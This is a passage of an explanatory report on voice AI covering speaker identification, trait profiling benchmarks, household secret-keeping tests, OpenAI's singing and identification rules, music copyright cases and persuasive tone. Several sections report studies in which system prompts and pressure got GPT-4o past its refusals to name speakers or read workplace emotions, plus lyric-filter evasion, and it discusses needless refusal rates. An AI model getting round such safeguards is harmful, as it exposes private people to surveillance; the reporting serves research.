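Suppose an identification program wrongly matches two different people once in every 1,000 comparisons. If it compares a stranger's voice with N people, and its errors are independent, then:

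P(at least one false match) = 1 − 0.999^N

If a program has an independent 0.1 percent chance of a false match each time it compares a speaker with someone else's stored voice, the chance of at least one false match is 0.4 percent for a household of four and 63 percent for a database of 1,000 people. A program that works well at home could therefore wrongly identify innocent people if an investigator used it to search a large collection of voices.

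### How a general model could learn names

A speech model can learn to identify speakers even if its developer did not build in that ability. *The Model Hears You* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the ability probably comes from training material that pairs recordings with the speakers' identities. For example, a podcast host introduces a guest by name, and the guest then talks for an hour. A model predicts such material better if it connects the guest's timbre with her name.

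To tell who is speaking, a model must retain information about the voice, which seems to happen even when nobody intends it. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) examined four networks built to analyse sounds in general. With two seconds of a person's speech for comparison, an attacker identified speakers from the embeddings of one network, CLAP, with a balanced accuracy of 0.72. For the other three, balanced accuracy was between 0.43 and 0.52.

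Evidence for the link between voice and name is less direct. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes attempts to work out whether particular recordings were in two models' training data. Once the researchers controlled for differences in acoustic conditions, the attempts did little better than guessing, so the models had apparently not memorised individual recordings. But the paper leaves open the possibility that models memorise connections between a speaker's vocal characteristics and the words spoken. A model could therefore connect a podcast host's voice with his name without having memorised any single episode.

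Open models are poor at deciding whether two clips come from the same person. *Can Audio Large Language Models Verify Speaker Identity?* (Ren, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on deliberately difficult pairs, such as two people of the same gender, or one person recorded more than ten years apart. Guessing would score 50 percent. The best result was about 74 percent, on clips longer than six seconds. No model reached 60 percent when the two clips differed in recording device, dialect or distance from the microphone.

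The ability to recognise speakers is fairly easy to add. Ren and colleagues raised one model's accuracy to about 95 percent in the easier conditions by adjusting 18 million parameters, using 9 million training pairs. ECAPA-TDNN, the speaker-recognition network used in AudioGuard, was still better in most conditions, though not on clips shorter than two seconds.

Such training may not carry over to new recordings. *TS-SP* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cut the equal error rate of another open model, Qwen2.5-Omni, from 32 to 4.4 percent on recordings similar to its training data. On a collection of Chinese recordings, the rate was 16.7 percent. At its normal threshold, the model also accepted 65 percent of the pairs from different people as the same person, so a bank that relied on it could let in most impostors.

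Despite these results, a model may still be able to name celebrities. Comparing two strangers' voices requires a general skill, but a famous voice may occur thousands of times in the training data.

### GPT-4o's rule

In 2024, OpenAI said it restricted speaker identification because the capability could expose private individuals, or public figures in obscure recordings, and could help people carry out surveillance.

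OpenAI therefore trained GPT-4o to refuse requests to identify a person by voice. The model may still answer if the content explicitly identifies the speaker, as when the recording begins "Hello, this is Maria Lopez". It may also identify famous quotations, so it should answer "Abraham Lincoln" when an unknown person says "four score and seven years ago". It should refuse to identify a celebrity who says an ordinary sentence.

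In both permitted cases, the model could answer from a transcript alone, so the rule in effect requires it to behave as if it had only read the words. An answer that follows the rule can still be wrong, since a caller who says she is Maria Lopez may be lying.

OpenAI reported how often an early version and the released version behaved correctly:

| Correct behaviour | Early GPT-4o | Released GPT-4o |
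|---|---|---|
| Refuse to identify the speaker | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Answer the request | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The two scores should be read together, because a model that refused every request would score 1.0 on the first row and 0 on the second. Both scores rose, so training must have made the model better at distinguishing the two kinds of request, not just more cautious.

The remaining errors are mostly needless refusals. Given 1,000 requests it should refuse and 1,000 it should answer, the released model would wrongly answer about 20 and wrongly refuse about 170. That balance makes sense if exposing a stranger does much more harm than failing to recognise Lincoln's words. A developer could probably reduce the needless refusals by making the model answer more readily, but it would then also name more people from their voices.

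OpenAI did not publish the number of recordings in this test. Its red teamers also tested GPT-Live for speaker and trait identification in 2026, but OpenAI published no scores for either.

### Twelve public figures

The score of 0.98 is a poor guide to how the model responds when people try to get round the rule. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-4o received system prompts designed to do this and was asked to identify 12 public figures, including politicians, entertainers, researchers and a poet. It refused at most 16 percent of the requests for any one person, and less than 7 percent for most of them.

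The researchers took 150 clips of each of the 12 speakers from videos published after GPT-4o's training data ended, so the model could not have learned those recordings. They also removed every clip whose speaker GPT-4o could identify from the transcript. Excluding refusals, its accuracy on the remaining clips was 100 percent for Donald Trump, 72 percent for Kamala Harris and 64 percent for Barack Obama, but only 11.5 percent for the poet Ocean Vuong. The unweighted average across all 12 speakers was 51 percent.

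Fame does not fully explain the differences. GPT-4o identified Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, in 70 percent of his clips, but identified Jimmy Donaldson (MrBeast), a far more famous YouTuber, in only 32 percent. Sanderson usually narrates alone, which may have given the model cleaner examples of his voice.

The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4o could recognise some famous voices, but the percentages probably exaggerate how much it learned from timbre alone. The transcript filter removed clips whose words were enough to identify the speaker, but the words and voice together might still do so. For example, a lecture on computer vision narrows the possibilities, and a woman's voice narrows them further. The published accuracies also don't include how often the model gave each name to the wrong person, so a model that answers "Donald Trump" too readily will score well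 on Trump's clips.

Private individuals are at less risk from this ability, because few of them appear by name in training data. They are more exposed to dedicated programs that compare a recording with a database of voices, and GPT-4o's refusals do not stop anyone from using them.

### Accents, intelligence and the cases in between

OpenAI sorts questions about a speaker's traits into two groups. One of them, ungrounded inference, covers conclusions that the audio alone could not establish, such as the speaker's intelligence, personality, race, religion, politics, occupation, appearance, gender identity, sexual preference or criminal history. GPT-4o should refuse to guess at any of these.

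OpenAI uses the term "sensitive trait attribution" for conclusions that the audio could plausibly support, such as those about a speaker's accent or nationality. GPT-4o should answer these questions cautiously, for example by saying that the speaker sounds like they have a British accent.

Correct behaviour on these questions rose from 60 percent in the early version to 84 percent in the released one. Because a single score covers both groups, the remaining 16 percent could be guesses about people's intelligence, refusals to describe an accent, or both. The guesses would be a much more serious failure.

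The two groups also involve different harms. A guess about intelligence is likely to be wrong, or to repeat a prejudice about how clever people sound. A correct guess about nationality can itself do harm, for example by helping someone sort recordings of migrants by origin. If models learned to estimate income accurately from a voice, income would no longer count as ungrounded, but revealing it would invade the speaker's privacy more. A rule based only on the strength of the evidence would therefore allow more profiling as models improved.

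Gender is an awkward case for the distinction. *SpeakerCard-1M* (2026) had models choose between two descriptions of a speaker, one of which contradicted the recording, so guessing would score 50 percent:

| Model | Gender | Accent | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 95% | 82% | 64% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 95% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT audio mini | 88% | 61% | 71% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 54% | 46% | 53% |

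All four models did better on gender than on accent, yet OpenAI lets GPT-4o describe an accent and classes gender identity as an ungrounded inference. This is defensible because pitch and resonance are evidence about a person's body and habits of speech, which may not match their gender identity. A model that guesses from the voice will be wrong more often about transgender people, for whom the mistake may hurt most. It could avoid the problem by describing the voice as low or high instead of guessing the person's gender.

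Age appears on neither of OpenAI's lists. Refusing to consider it at all would be unsafe, as in the VoxSafeBench example of a child who asks how to replace a light bulb. Wang and colleagues, who devised that test, also expect a model to refuse when someone plays a clip and asks for sensitive facts about the speaker. A model can meet both demands by adjusting its advice to the speaker's age without stating it. It would still be estimating every user's age, including that of adults who would rather it did not.

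Health is also missing from the lists. Anyone can recognise a cough, but a cough doesn't establish its cause. It also matters who asks. A user who asks whether she sounds hoarse has agreed to the inference, but a job applicant hasn't agreed to it when a prospective employer asks the same question. OpenAI's published distinction depends on what the audio can support and doesn't account for consent.

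### How much HearSay's models inferred

The largest test of such inferences covered here is *HearSay Benchmark*, published in January 2026. Wang, Lin and colleagues collected 22,064 real recordings and asked 13 models about eight attributes of the speakers.

Most of the recordings came from public lectures. A program extracted facts about each lecturer from official biographies and public records. The researchers discarded everything it had inferred, and people checked the rest. Three existing collections supplied further labels for age, weight and health. The health recordings were coughs, laughter, sighs and similar sounds, so they don't test whether a model can recognise illness in ordinary speech.

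The researchers told the models to ignore the words and give their best inference from the voice. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, and the researchers calculated three measures:

- The inference accuracy rate is the number of correct answers divided by the number of all recordings, so a refusal counts as wrong.
- The answer refusal rate is the share of recordings for which the model refuses to answer.
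- The blind bias rate is how often a model gives a particular answer when the recording is empty.

To illustrate the third measure, suppose a model answers "high income" for 80 of 100 empty recordings and 79 of 100 real ones. The voices have made almost no difference to its answers.

The table gives the accuracy for each attribute, with refusal rates in brackets for two of the closed models.

| Attribute | Average of nine open models | Best model | GPT-4o-Audio (refused) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (refused) |
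|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 93% | 96% | 4% (63%) | 94% (1%) |
| Health | 43% | 50% | 35% (20%) | 45% (1%) |
| Age | 31% | 50% | 3% (26%) | 39% (0%) |
| Social stratum | 27% | 47% | 15% (49%) | 47% (5%) |
| Accent | 26% | 54% | 6% (54%) | 54% (1%) |
| Income | 26% | 61% | 0% (94%) | 35% (46%) |
| Weight | 25% | 44% | 0% (100%) | 39% (1%) |
| Education | 15% | 58% | 21% (65%) | 9% (29%) |

The paper's headline figure of 92.89 percent for gender is the average for the open models only. Including the four closed models lowers it to about 85 percent. The model in the GPT column may be smaller than its name suggests, because the appendix lists it as GPT-4o-mini-audio.

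Low accuracy can mean that a model protects privacy, lacks the ability or gives vague answers. GPT-4o-Audio refused 63 percent of the gender questions and was right on only about 12 percent of the others. This is far worse than guessing, so many of those replies were probably too vague for the judge to accept. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 35 percent of the income questions overall, but it refused nearly half of them and was right on about 64 percent of those it answered, so its overall accuracy greatly understates its ability to expose people's incomes.

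Qwen3-Omni-Flash, a version of Qwen3-Omni, had the best income score, 61 percent. Its answers with real audio differed considerably from its blind guesses, so it was using the recordings, though not necessarily only the voices. One example answer in the paper supports a guess of "Ph.D." partly by citing the formal, academic setting of the speech. A model might infer a lecturer's education and income from the acoustics of a lecture hall.

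MERaLiON had the second-highest income score, 52 percent, but its answers hardly differed from its blind guesses. A model that mostly repeats one answer can score 52 percent only if about half the recordings carry that label. That share is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of their categories as well balanced, and it weakens the income results as evidence of profiling from the voice.

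The researchers tried to rule out clues in the words by giving the models transcripts instead of audio. Accuracy fell below chance. This suggests that the models often gave no definite answer, which would make the transcripts look less informative than they were.

### Does reasoning make profiling better?

Wang, Lin and colleagues also asked the models to describe the voice and reason step by step before answering. The effect depended on the model. Qwen3-Omni-Flash's accuracy rose by 22.1 percentage points on accent, 10.8 on income and 7.0 on education, but Kimi-Audio's fell by 13.7 points on income and Qwen2.5-Omni's fell by 23.5 on weight.

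These changes don't fit the main results if those were direct answers. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 19.1 percent on weight in the main results, so its score could not have fallen by 23.5 points from there. The researchers also describe the gain on accent as 4.5-fold, which is consistent with reasoning raising the score from about 6.3 percent to the 28.4 percent in the main results. The main results therefore seem to include reasoning, at least for these models. If so, Qwen3-Omni-Flash's direct accuracy on income was about 50 percent, not 61.

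The claim that stronger reasoning increases the privacy risk is based mainly on evidence from one model. It is still plausible, because a model that lists the features of an accent before naming it has more information on which to base its answer.

In a further test, the researchers told six models to respect privacy and avoid speculating about sensitive attributes. The average refusal rate rose from 28 to almost 100 percent for income and from 5 to 58 percent for education, but stayed at 0.9 percent for gender. The models may not have treated gender as speculation, since they usually got it right. A general request to avoid guessing therefore won't stop a model from stating a trait it can infer easily, so a developer who wants it to refuse has to name the trait.

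### When a trait affects the answer

A model that refuses to state a speaker's trait can still use it. He et al. had 43 synthetic voices say "I consider myself a great construction worker" and asked GPT-4o whether each speaker deserved promotion. It recommended promotion for 65 percent of the male voices and 35 percent of the female ones. For a makeup salesperson, the figures were 45 and 26 percent.

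The sample is small, and the first result amounts to 13 of 20 male voices and 8 of 23 female ones. Some variations of the test also showed less bias, or none. But every voice said the same words, so a text model given a transcript could not have treated the speakers differently.

He and colleagues propose applying the principle of least privilege from computer security, which gives each part of a system only the information it needs. An assistant that sets timers could work from a transcript. A pronunciation tutor needs the sound, but a program could first alter the features that identify the speaker.

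They acknowledge the objection that training a model to refuse improper requests would be simpler, but reply that people can easily get round refusals, as happened in their own experiments. Least privilege also guards against hidden bias, which refusals do not address. Its main drawback is that using a transcript removes useful information along with the sensitive kind. Altering only the speaker's identity is difficult when the same audio tokens carry identity, words and emotion.

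### Keeping secrets in a shared home

Some assistants need to recognise who is speaking. If one person sets a timer for pasta and another sets one for laundry, the assistant has to tell their voices apart to answer "How long is left on my timer?" Privacy can also depend on this ability, for instance when a teenager tells a kitchen assistant about a medical appointment and her brother later asks what she said.

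Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VoxPrivacy*, tested nine models on this problem. The benchmark has 7,107 spoken examples in English and Chinese, at three levels of difficulty:

1. A speaker tells the assistant not to share a secret with anyone, and it should refuse everyone who asks.
2. A speaker says something like "Let's keep this between us", and the assistant should reveal the secret only to that speaker.
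3. A speaker mentions something private without asking for secrecy, such as worry about medical results. The assistant should recognise that it is private and reveal it only to that speaker.

At the second and third levels, a model that always kept the secret or always revealed it would be right about half the time. These are the accuracies in English:

| Model | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
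| Kimi-Audio | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 66% |
| Kimi-Audio after training for this task | 84% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reading text with speakers labelled | 88% | 85% |

Most of the open models did no better than Kimi-Audio did before its additional training. They could follow a conversation between two people, since they correctly answered about 90 percent or more of the questions about information that was not private. They failed when the answer had to depend on who was asking.

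At the third level, nobody had told the models that the information was secret. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 85 percent there when it read the conversation with each speaker labelled, but 55 percent when it had to work from the audio. It had enough common sense to get most of the text cases right, so much of its difficulty must come from recognising who is speaking or using that knowledge. The researchers instead conclude that the main barrier is common sense, not voice processing, because capable models did worse at this level.

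Most of the audio was synthetic, but the pattern was similar when 18 volunteers recorded a sample of the dialogues. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75 and 71 percent, and the specially trained model scored 88 and 80 percent. When the person asking sounded like the owner of the secret, the trained model's accuracy at level 2 fell by about six percentage points in each language. Siblings often sound alike, so a real household may contain many pairs of similar voices.

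Identifying a speaker would be even harder if the voice were cloned. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that open models are highly vulnerable to voice cloning when they check a speaker's identity. An assistant should therefore require more than a familiar voice before it unlocks a door or moves money.

### Recognition without naming strangers

Forbidding a model to distinguish voices at all would make some useful services worse or impossible. Meeting notes are of little use if they attribute remarks to the wrong people. A deaf person reading live captions needs to know when the speaker changes, and a blind person in a group may want to know who has just joined the conversation.

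Few useful applications require a model to name an unknown voice. Diarisation is enough for captions that say "speaker 2", and participants in a meeting can enter their own names. A household assistant that has been told a secret only has to decide whether the person asking about it is the one who shared it. The surveillance danger is greatest when someone can turn any recording, such as a secretly taped protest meeting, into a list of names. GPT-4o's rule against naming people from their voices still allows most of the useful applications.

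Speaker identification still harms bystanders. An assistant has to analyse a visiting plumber's voice to establish that he is not a member of the household, and he may not know it is listening. A company can limit the harm by processing the audio on the device and deleting the result at once, but it cannot get his consent before he speaks.

### What the law counts as a voiceprint

The Illinois voiceprint law mentioned earlier, the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), requires informed, written consent and lets individuals sue for damages. People file hundreds of lawsuits under it each year, many about facial recognition.

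A speaker embedding that a company stores to recognise a customer fits the ordinary idea of a voiceprint. A general speech model is harder to classify. According to He and colleagues, it is unsettled whether its internal numbers count as voiceprints, or whether an ability to name someone proves that the model has stored one. If courts accepted that ability as proof, developers might be unable to comply, because they have no reliable way to remove one person's voice from a trained model.

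Courts may hesitate to go that far. In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* (2024), Facebook defeated a BIPA claim after the court warned against imposing "extraordinary burdens on businesses". Facebook would have had to seek consent from everyone who appeared in a photo a user uploaded. The developer of a voice assistant could make a similar argument about the plumber.

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives special protection to biometric data that a company processes to uniquely identify a person. The company generally needs explicit consent or another specific exception to process such data. A meeting service that matches voices to names seems to fall under this rule, while an assistant that processes speech only to answer a question may not. A recording of an identifiable person is still personal data under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

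The EU AI Act prohibits using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies even if the inference is accurate and nobody suffers discrimination. A call centre that used a voice model to judge whether its staff sounded cheerful would probably break it. The Act does not ban a general assistant from responding to a user's mood at home.

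A model may be unable to determine which of these settings it is in. He and colleagues tested this with 174 recordings of actors speaking neutral sentences happily or angrily. They told GPT-4o to refuse if a request concerned a workplace, then described the speaker as a client talking to a paralegal and pressed it to answer. Given the recordings, it refused only 43 percent of the time, but it always refused when given only the transcript.

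Among the recordings it did classify, GPT-4o recognised 85 percent of the happy ones but only 48 percent of the angry ones, which is no better than guessing between the two. It is also debatable whether the ban protects a law firm's client, who doesn't work there. But an employer can't safely rely on an instruction in the prompt to keep a voice model within the law, particularly if the employer's own staff are asking.

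## Why do developers stop voice assistants from singing?

A few seconds of song can infringe several people's rights, and a voice assistant has almost no time to work out whose. Singing was one of GPT-4o's attractions when OpenAI presented it in May 2024. Allyn (2024), in *OpenAI releases latest ChatGPT*, reported on a chatbot that could talk, laugh and sing. By August, OpenAI had instructed the model not to sing at all.

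### Four rights in one song

Suppose a user asks an assistant to sing "Atemlos durch die Nacht" in the style of Helene Fischer, the German singer who had a hit with it in 2013. Kristina Bach wrote the words and the tune. Each part of the answer may touch a different right:

| What the user hears | Right it touches | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The words | Copyright in the lyrics | Bach or her publisher |
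| The tune | Copyright in the composition | Bach or her publisher |
| Sound copied from the record | Rights in the recording | The record company, and often the performer |
| Fischer's recognisable voice | Voice-likeness law | Fischer |

The right in the third row covers only the sounds on the record itself. Under American law, a new performance doesn't infringe the copyright in a recording, however closely the singer imitates it. An assistant that sang the song in a preset voice could therefore infringe only the first two rights.

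A new song that shares only Fischer's beat and mood may involve none of the four. Suno, whose program generates songs from written prompts, relies on this point in defending a proposed class action by musicians who accuse it of copying their identifying attributes. *AI Co. Suno Seeks Toss Of Musicians' Claims It Copies Styles* (Adlin, 2026) reports Suno's argument that American copyright law doesn't protect an artist's style.

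### How OpenAI kept GPT-4o from singing

OpenAI described four safeguards in August 2024, each of which covers a gap in the others:

1. It trained the model to refuse requests for copyrighted content, including audio. This cannot help when the model produces music that nobody requested.
2. It adapted some of its text filters to audio conversations. Such a filter can recognise famous lyrics in a transcript, but not a hummed tune.
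3. It built filters to detect and block output containing music.
4. It instructed the model not to sing during the limited alpha, the early trial of Advanced Voice Mode with a small group of subscribers.

Voice assistants can produce music that users didn't request. An OpenAI release note for a later version of Advanced Voice Mode, reposted on time.graphics, warns of rare "hallucinations" that sound like advertisements, gibberish or background music.

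OpenAI published scores for its voice classifier and for refusals to identify speakers, but none for music, and the public evidence is mainly clips. *Watch ChatGPT's new voice mode sing, mimic accents, and correct pronunciation* reported that within days of the alpha's launch, users had posted recordings of ChatGPT singing "Happy Birthday" as a blues and imitating frogs and cats singing it. These clips don't prove that the safeguards failed. They may predate the instruction not to sing, since OpenAI hasn't said when it added it, and "Happy Birthday" has been free to sing in the United States since a court case ended in 2016.

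### What the current rules allow

OpenAI no longer publishes a clear rule about singing. Its help page, *ChatGPT Voice*, explains how to change the assistant's tone and pace but does not mention singing. The GPT-Live system card does not mention music or copyright either. If the assistant refuses to sing, users cannot tell from these documents whether the refusal is a policy or a mistake.

According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*, the company's video generator, Sora, blocks attempts to generate music that imitates living artists or existing works, and OpenAI honours takedown requests from creators.

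Google encourages people to make music in the Gemini app, but through a song generator separate from spoken conversation. Google's *Lyria 3.5* offers adults tracks of up to three minutes with sung vocals, all carrying the SynthID watermark. Gemini treats an artist's name in a prompt as "broad creative inspiration", according to Google's *A new way to express yourself*, which introduced an earlier version in February 2026. The Next Web's *Google brings its Lyria 3.5 music model to every Gemini user* reports that filters block requests for particular artists' voices and for copyrighted lyrics. Allowing songs that draw on an artist's style but not ones that copy their voice roughly follows the law.

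Google also checks finished songs against existing content, but admits that its approach "might not be foolproof". Song generators are easier to check than live assistants because a filter can examine the whole track before the user hears it.

### Detecting music, a recording or a melody

The simplest filter is a music detector, which checks whether audio contains music. Engineers train a classifier on labelled examples of speech and music, and it estimates the probability that each short stretch of sound contains music. It needs no list of songs, but it cannot distinguish a copyrighted song from an old lullaby whose copyright has expired.

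Audio fingerprinting detects a particular recording. A common method finds the strongest points in the spectrogram, turns pairs of them into codes, each made of two frequencies and the time between them, and looks up the codes in a database. If codes found 1.0, 1.8 and 2.5 seconds into a clip appear at 61.0, 61.8 and 62.5 seconds in a recording, the constant 60-second difference suggests that the clip comes from that recording. A new performance has a different voice and slightly different timing, so its codes don't line up with those of the original recording.

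Melody matching compares the tune instead. The first six notes of "Happy Birthday" move by 0, +2, −2, +5 and −1 semitones in any key, so a program that compares these steps can recognise the song whoever sings it. Newer programs use a neural network that gives different performances of one song similar embeddings, much as a speaker-recognition network does for recordings of one person.

The table shows what each program would do if it worked perfectly and its database held only protected songs.

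| Output | Music detector | Fingerprint | Melody matcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public-domain lullaby in a preset voice | Blocks | Allows | Allows |
| A protected song in a preset voice | Blocks | Allows | Blocks |
| A copy of the original record | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Protected lyrics, spoken | Allows | Allows | Allows |

Only a text filter would catch the last case. Melody matching seems the best fit for the others, but it needs several notes to identify a tune, and by then the user has heard them. Many songs also share short phrases, so deciding after five notes would produce false alarms. The developer would also need a current list of protected songs for every country, since copyrights expire at different times. A ban on singing avoids this work, which probably explains why OpenAI chose one for a small trial. But the ban also prevents the assistant from singing a lullaby for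 a parent or a nursery rhyme for a language learner.

### How much music do models memorise?

A filter matters more if models tend to repeat their training material. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) points out that few developers measure this. *YuE* (2025), which describes an open model that turns lyrics into songs, is an exception. To make copying more likely, its developers gave the model 30 seconds of audio and the original lyrics. They then used ByteCover2, a melody-sensitive program, to compare 1,200 training samples with 1,200 generated ones. The highest 1 percent of similarity scores were well below those of known cover versions, and the developers concluded that YuE recombines musical patterns instead of reproducing whole songs.

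The test could have missed a fair amount of copying. Comparing every training sample with every generated one gives 1.44 million pairs, so the top 1 percent contains 14,400 pairs. Only 1,200 pairs match a generated song with its own source. If 100 of the songs had been near-copies, they would have made up 0.7 percent of the scores the researchers examined, a share that is easy to overlook in a distribution.

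Later work did find copying. *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026) cites *Bob's Confetti* (2025), in which the music model YuE replicated songs when given their exact lyrics. *Bob's Confetti* also found that people could get around the lyric filters of commercial song generators. It describes earlier work in which MusicGen, another music model, reproduced exact or nearly exact fragments when prompted with training samples. It also cites a study in which researchers hid inaudible watermarks in training audio and found them again in the model's output, so a model can pick up details of a recording that no listener would notice.

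*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) reports a much lower rate for a model that generates stems, the separate instrumental or vocal parts of a track. The researchers repeated the exact prompts and musical inputs from training, searched the training set for anything that resembled the results, and had listeners judge the closest matches. They found one reproduced recording whose rights holder was missing from the system's record of sources, and none when they used inputs from outside the training set. The count does not include every resemblance, because they excluded stems that followed their own input and copies whose owner was already in the record.

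How much a model copies depends on its training as well as its prompts. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* reports that some audio models memorise more when their training sets are smaller. Developers can also try to reduce copying during generation. *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* (2025) presents a method that steers each output away from memorised material, and the tutorial reports that this method reduced replication in an open model.

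All of these studies tested music or sound generators, often with prompts chosen to produce copies, so they cannot show how often a conversational model would sing a protected song to someone who hadn't asked for it.

### The Munich ruling on lyrics

GEMA, which collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over its models' use of lyrics from nine well-known German songs, including "Atemlos". On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court largely ruled in GEMA's favour.

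*Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT* (Klos, 2025) reports that both sides agreed OpenAI had used the lyrics in training. OpenAI argued that its models learn patterns from all their training data and do not store specific texts, and that users are responsible for what their prompts produce. It also relied on the exception in European copyright law for text and data mining, which allows some copying for automated analysis.

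The court rejected these defences. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the judges found that the models behind ChatGPT 4 and 4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and treated this memorisation as reproduction under copyright law. The court ruled that the outputs also infringed copyright. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, it ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics, disclose related revenue and pay damages, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. GEMA lost only its claim that ChatGPT had violated the lyricists' personality rights by attributing garbled versions to them.

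The case concerned text, but GPT-4o also powered Advanced Voice Mode. If the court is right, the model already contained the lyrics of these songs, and the assistant would only have had to add a melody to sing them. A ban on singing would not have been enough to comply with the order, which also covers written lyrics and the copy inside the model. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that developers may need output filters, licences or retraining to comply.

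The most disputed part of the Munich decision is whether a model "contains" a text that it can reproduce. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image generator was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures it had learned from. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, a legal commentary, calls some of the Munich court's reasoning helpful and some unconvincing.

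OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. The Court of Justice of the European Union may settle related questions in a Hungarian case, C-250/25. GEMA has also sued Suno in Munich, this time over compositions. That dispute is closer than the OpenAI case to what happens when an assistant sings.

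### The record companies against Suno and Udio

The main American music cases are about copying recordings for training. In June 2024, Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno and its rival Udio. The complaint against Suno originally listed 560 works. Universal and Sony later searched Suno's training data with the fingerprinting service Audible Magic and asked to add 61,026 more, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future of AI*. At the legal maximum of $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, potential damages would have risen from $84 million to more than $9 billion.

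The judge did not let the record companies expand the case, so they filed a second one in September 2026, as Muyskens (2026) reported in *Universal, Sony Expand IP Battle With AI Music Startup*. In its reply, Suno admitted taking training audio from YouTube, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026). Suno pleads fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence, and accuses the companies of misusing their copyrights.

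No court has yet decided whether Suno's training was fair use. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) gives 22 June 2027 as the deadline for motions that could decide the first case. One question is "market dilution", the theory that AI songs harm musicians by flooding the market even if none of them is a copy. Output filters check for copies, so they would not prevent this harm.

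In a separate dispute, music publishers are suing Anthropic for using song lyrics to train its chatbot, Claude. At a hearing in October 2026, the judge seemed open to the defence that the training, and the "mash-up" lyrics Claude produces, could be fair use (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). Nine days later she called the company's arguments "slippery" (Atkins, 2026, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). Remarks at a hearing are not a ruling, but they suggest that an American court may treat a mash-up of lyrics more leniently than a faithful copy.

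Some companies have agreed to licences instead of waiting for a verdict. Warner settled with Suno in November 2025. Universal and Warner have both settled with Udio, leaving Sony as the only major record company still suing it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings*. In June 2026, the American music publishers' association announced a deal with Udio under which songs and recordings have equal value in training. An assistant that sang well-known songs in its own preset voice would mainly need the publishers' permission, because it would use the song but not the recording.

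## Does emotional delivery make a model more persuasive or harder to leave?

An assistant's tone can influence people even when it keeps to its assigned voice, doesn't sing and doesn't identify speakers. Much of this is ordinary expressiveness, since most users would want an assistant to sound pleased about a new job and gentle about a death in the family.

Tone is manipulative when it changes what a listener believes or does in a way the listener would reject if aware of it. If an assistant sounds urgent because the user's frying pan is on fire, a user who knew the reason would approve. But if it sounds just as urgent about an insurance offer that never expires, a user who learned that the developer had added the urgency to increase sales would probably object. The two replies could match in pitch, speed and loudness, so nobody can identify manipulation from the sound alone.

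A tone can be manipulative even if the listener notices it. A listener may hear that a voice is close to tears without knowing that the developer kept that tone because it made conversations longer. The tones people would reject also vary. Someone who pays for a companion app may want it to sound sad when they say goodbye, but would be annoyed if their bank's assistant did the same.

### The same words in a different tone

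People who want to persuade usually change their words as well as their voice, so we can't tell from ordinary conversation how much the tone contributes. In *How the Voice Persuades*, Van Zant and Berger (2019) studied the voice separately from the words in four experiments with human speakers. Speakers who tried to persuade by changing how they spoke tended to speak louder. They shifted listeners' attitudes and choices, and could do so even when persuasive wording did not.

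Van Zant and Berger found that this tactic worked even when listeners noticed it, because the speakers seemed more confident without seeming less sincere. Listeners took the confidence as a sign that the speakers strongly believed their message.

It is reasonable to take a person's confident tone as a sign that they are right, because it has at least some connection with what they believe. The same tone is a poor guide to whether a speech model is right, because a developer can request it in a written prompt whether or not the model's answers are reliable. If an assistant says in a firm voice that the last train "probably" leaves at 11:40, the listener may become more certain than the word "probably" justifies. Many listeners would object to being influenced this way if they knew the developer could choose the tone.

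*Falling vocal intonation signals speaker confidence and conditionally boosts persuasion* (Vaughan-Johnston et al., 2024) reports that ending sentences on a falling pitch, which listeners hear as confident, made a message more persuasive only under certain conditions. According to the paper, a confident voice can prompt agreement directly or bias what people think about the message and the speaker.

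Synthetic speech makes such experiments more precise, because a program can say one sentence hundreds of times without getting tired or forgetting the instructions. In *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?* (2026), the researchers used a single artificial voice and varied its pitch movement, loudness and speed. They generated 100 versions of each sentence for each condition, then kept the ones that differed most in the intended feature and least in the other two. They measured the differences with Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the scores:

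d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

The selected recordings differed by 1.76 in duration, 1.14 in pitch variation and 0.81 in loudness when the researchers meant to vary those features, and by less than 0.25 when they didn't. Listeners judged only sarcasm, so the results don't measure persuasion. But researchers could use the method to test one part of a tone almost by itself.

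### Thirty-six listeners in China

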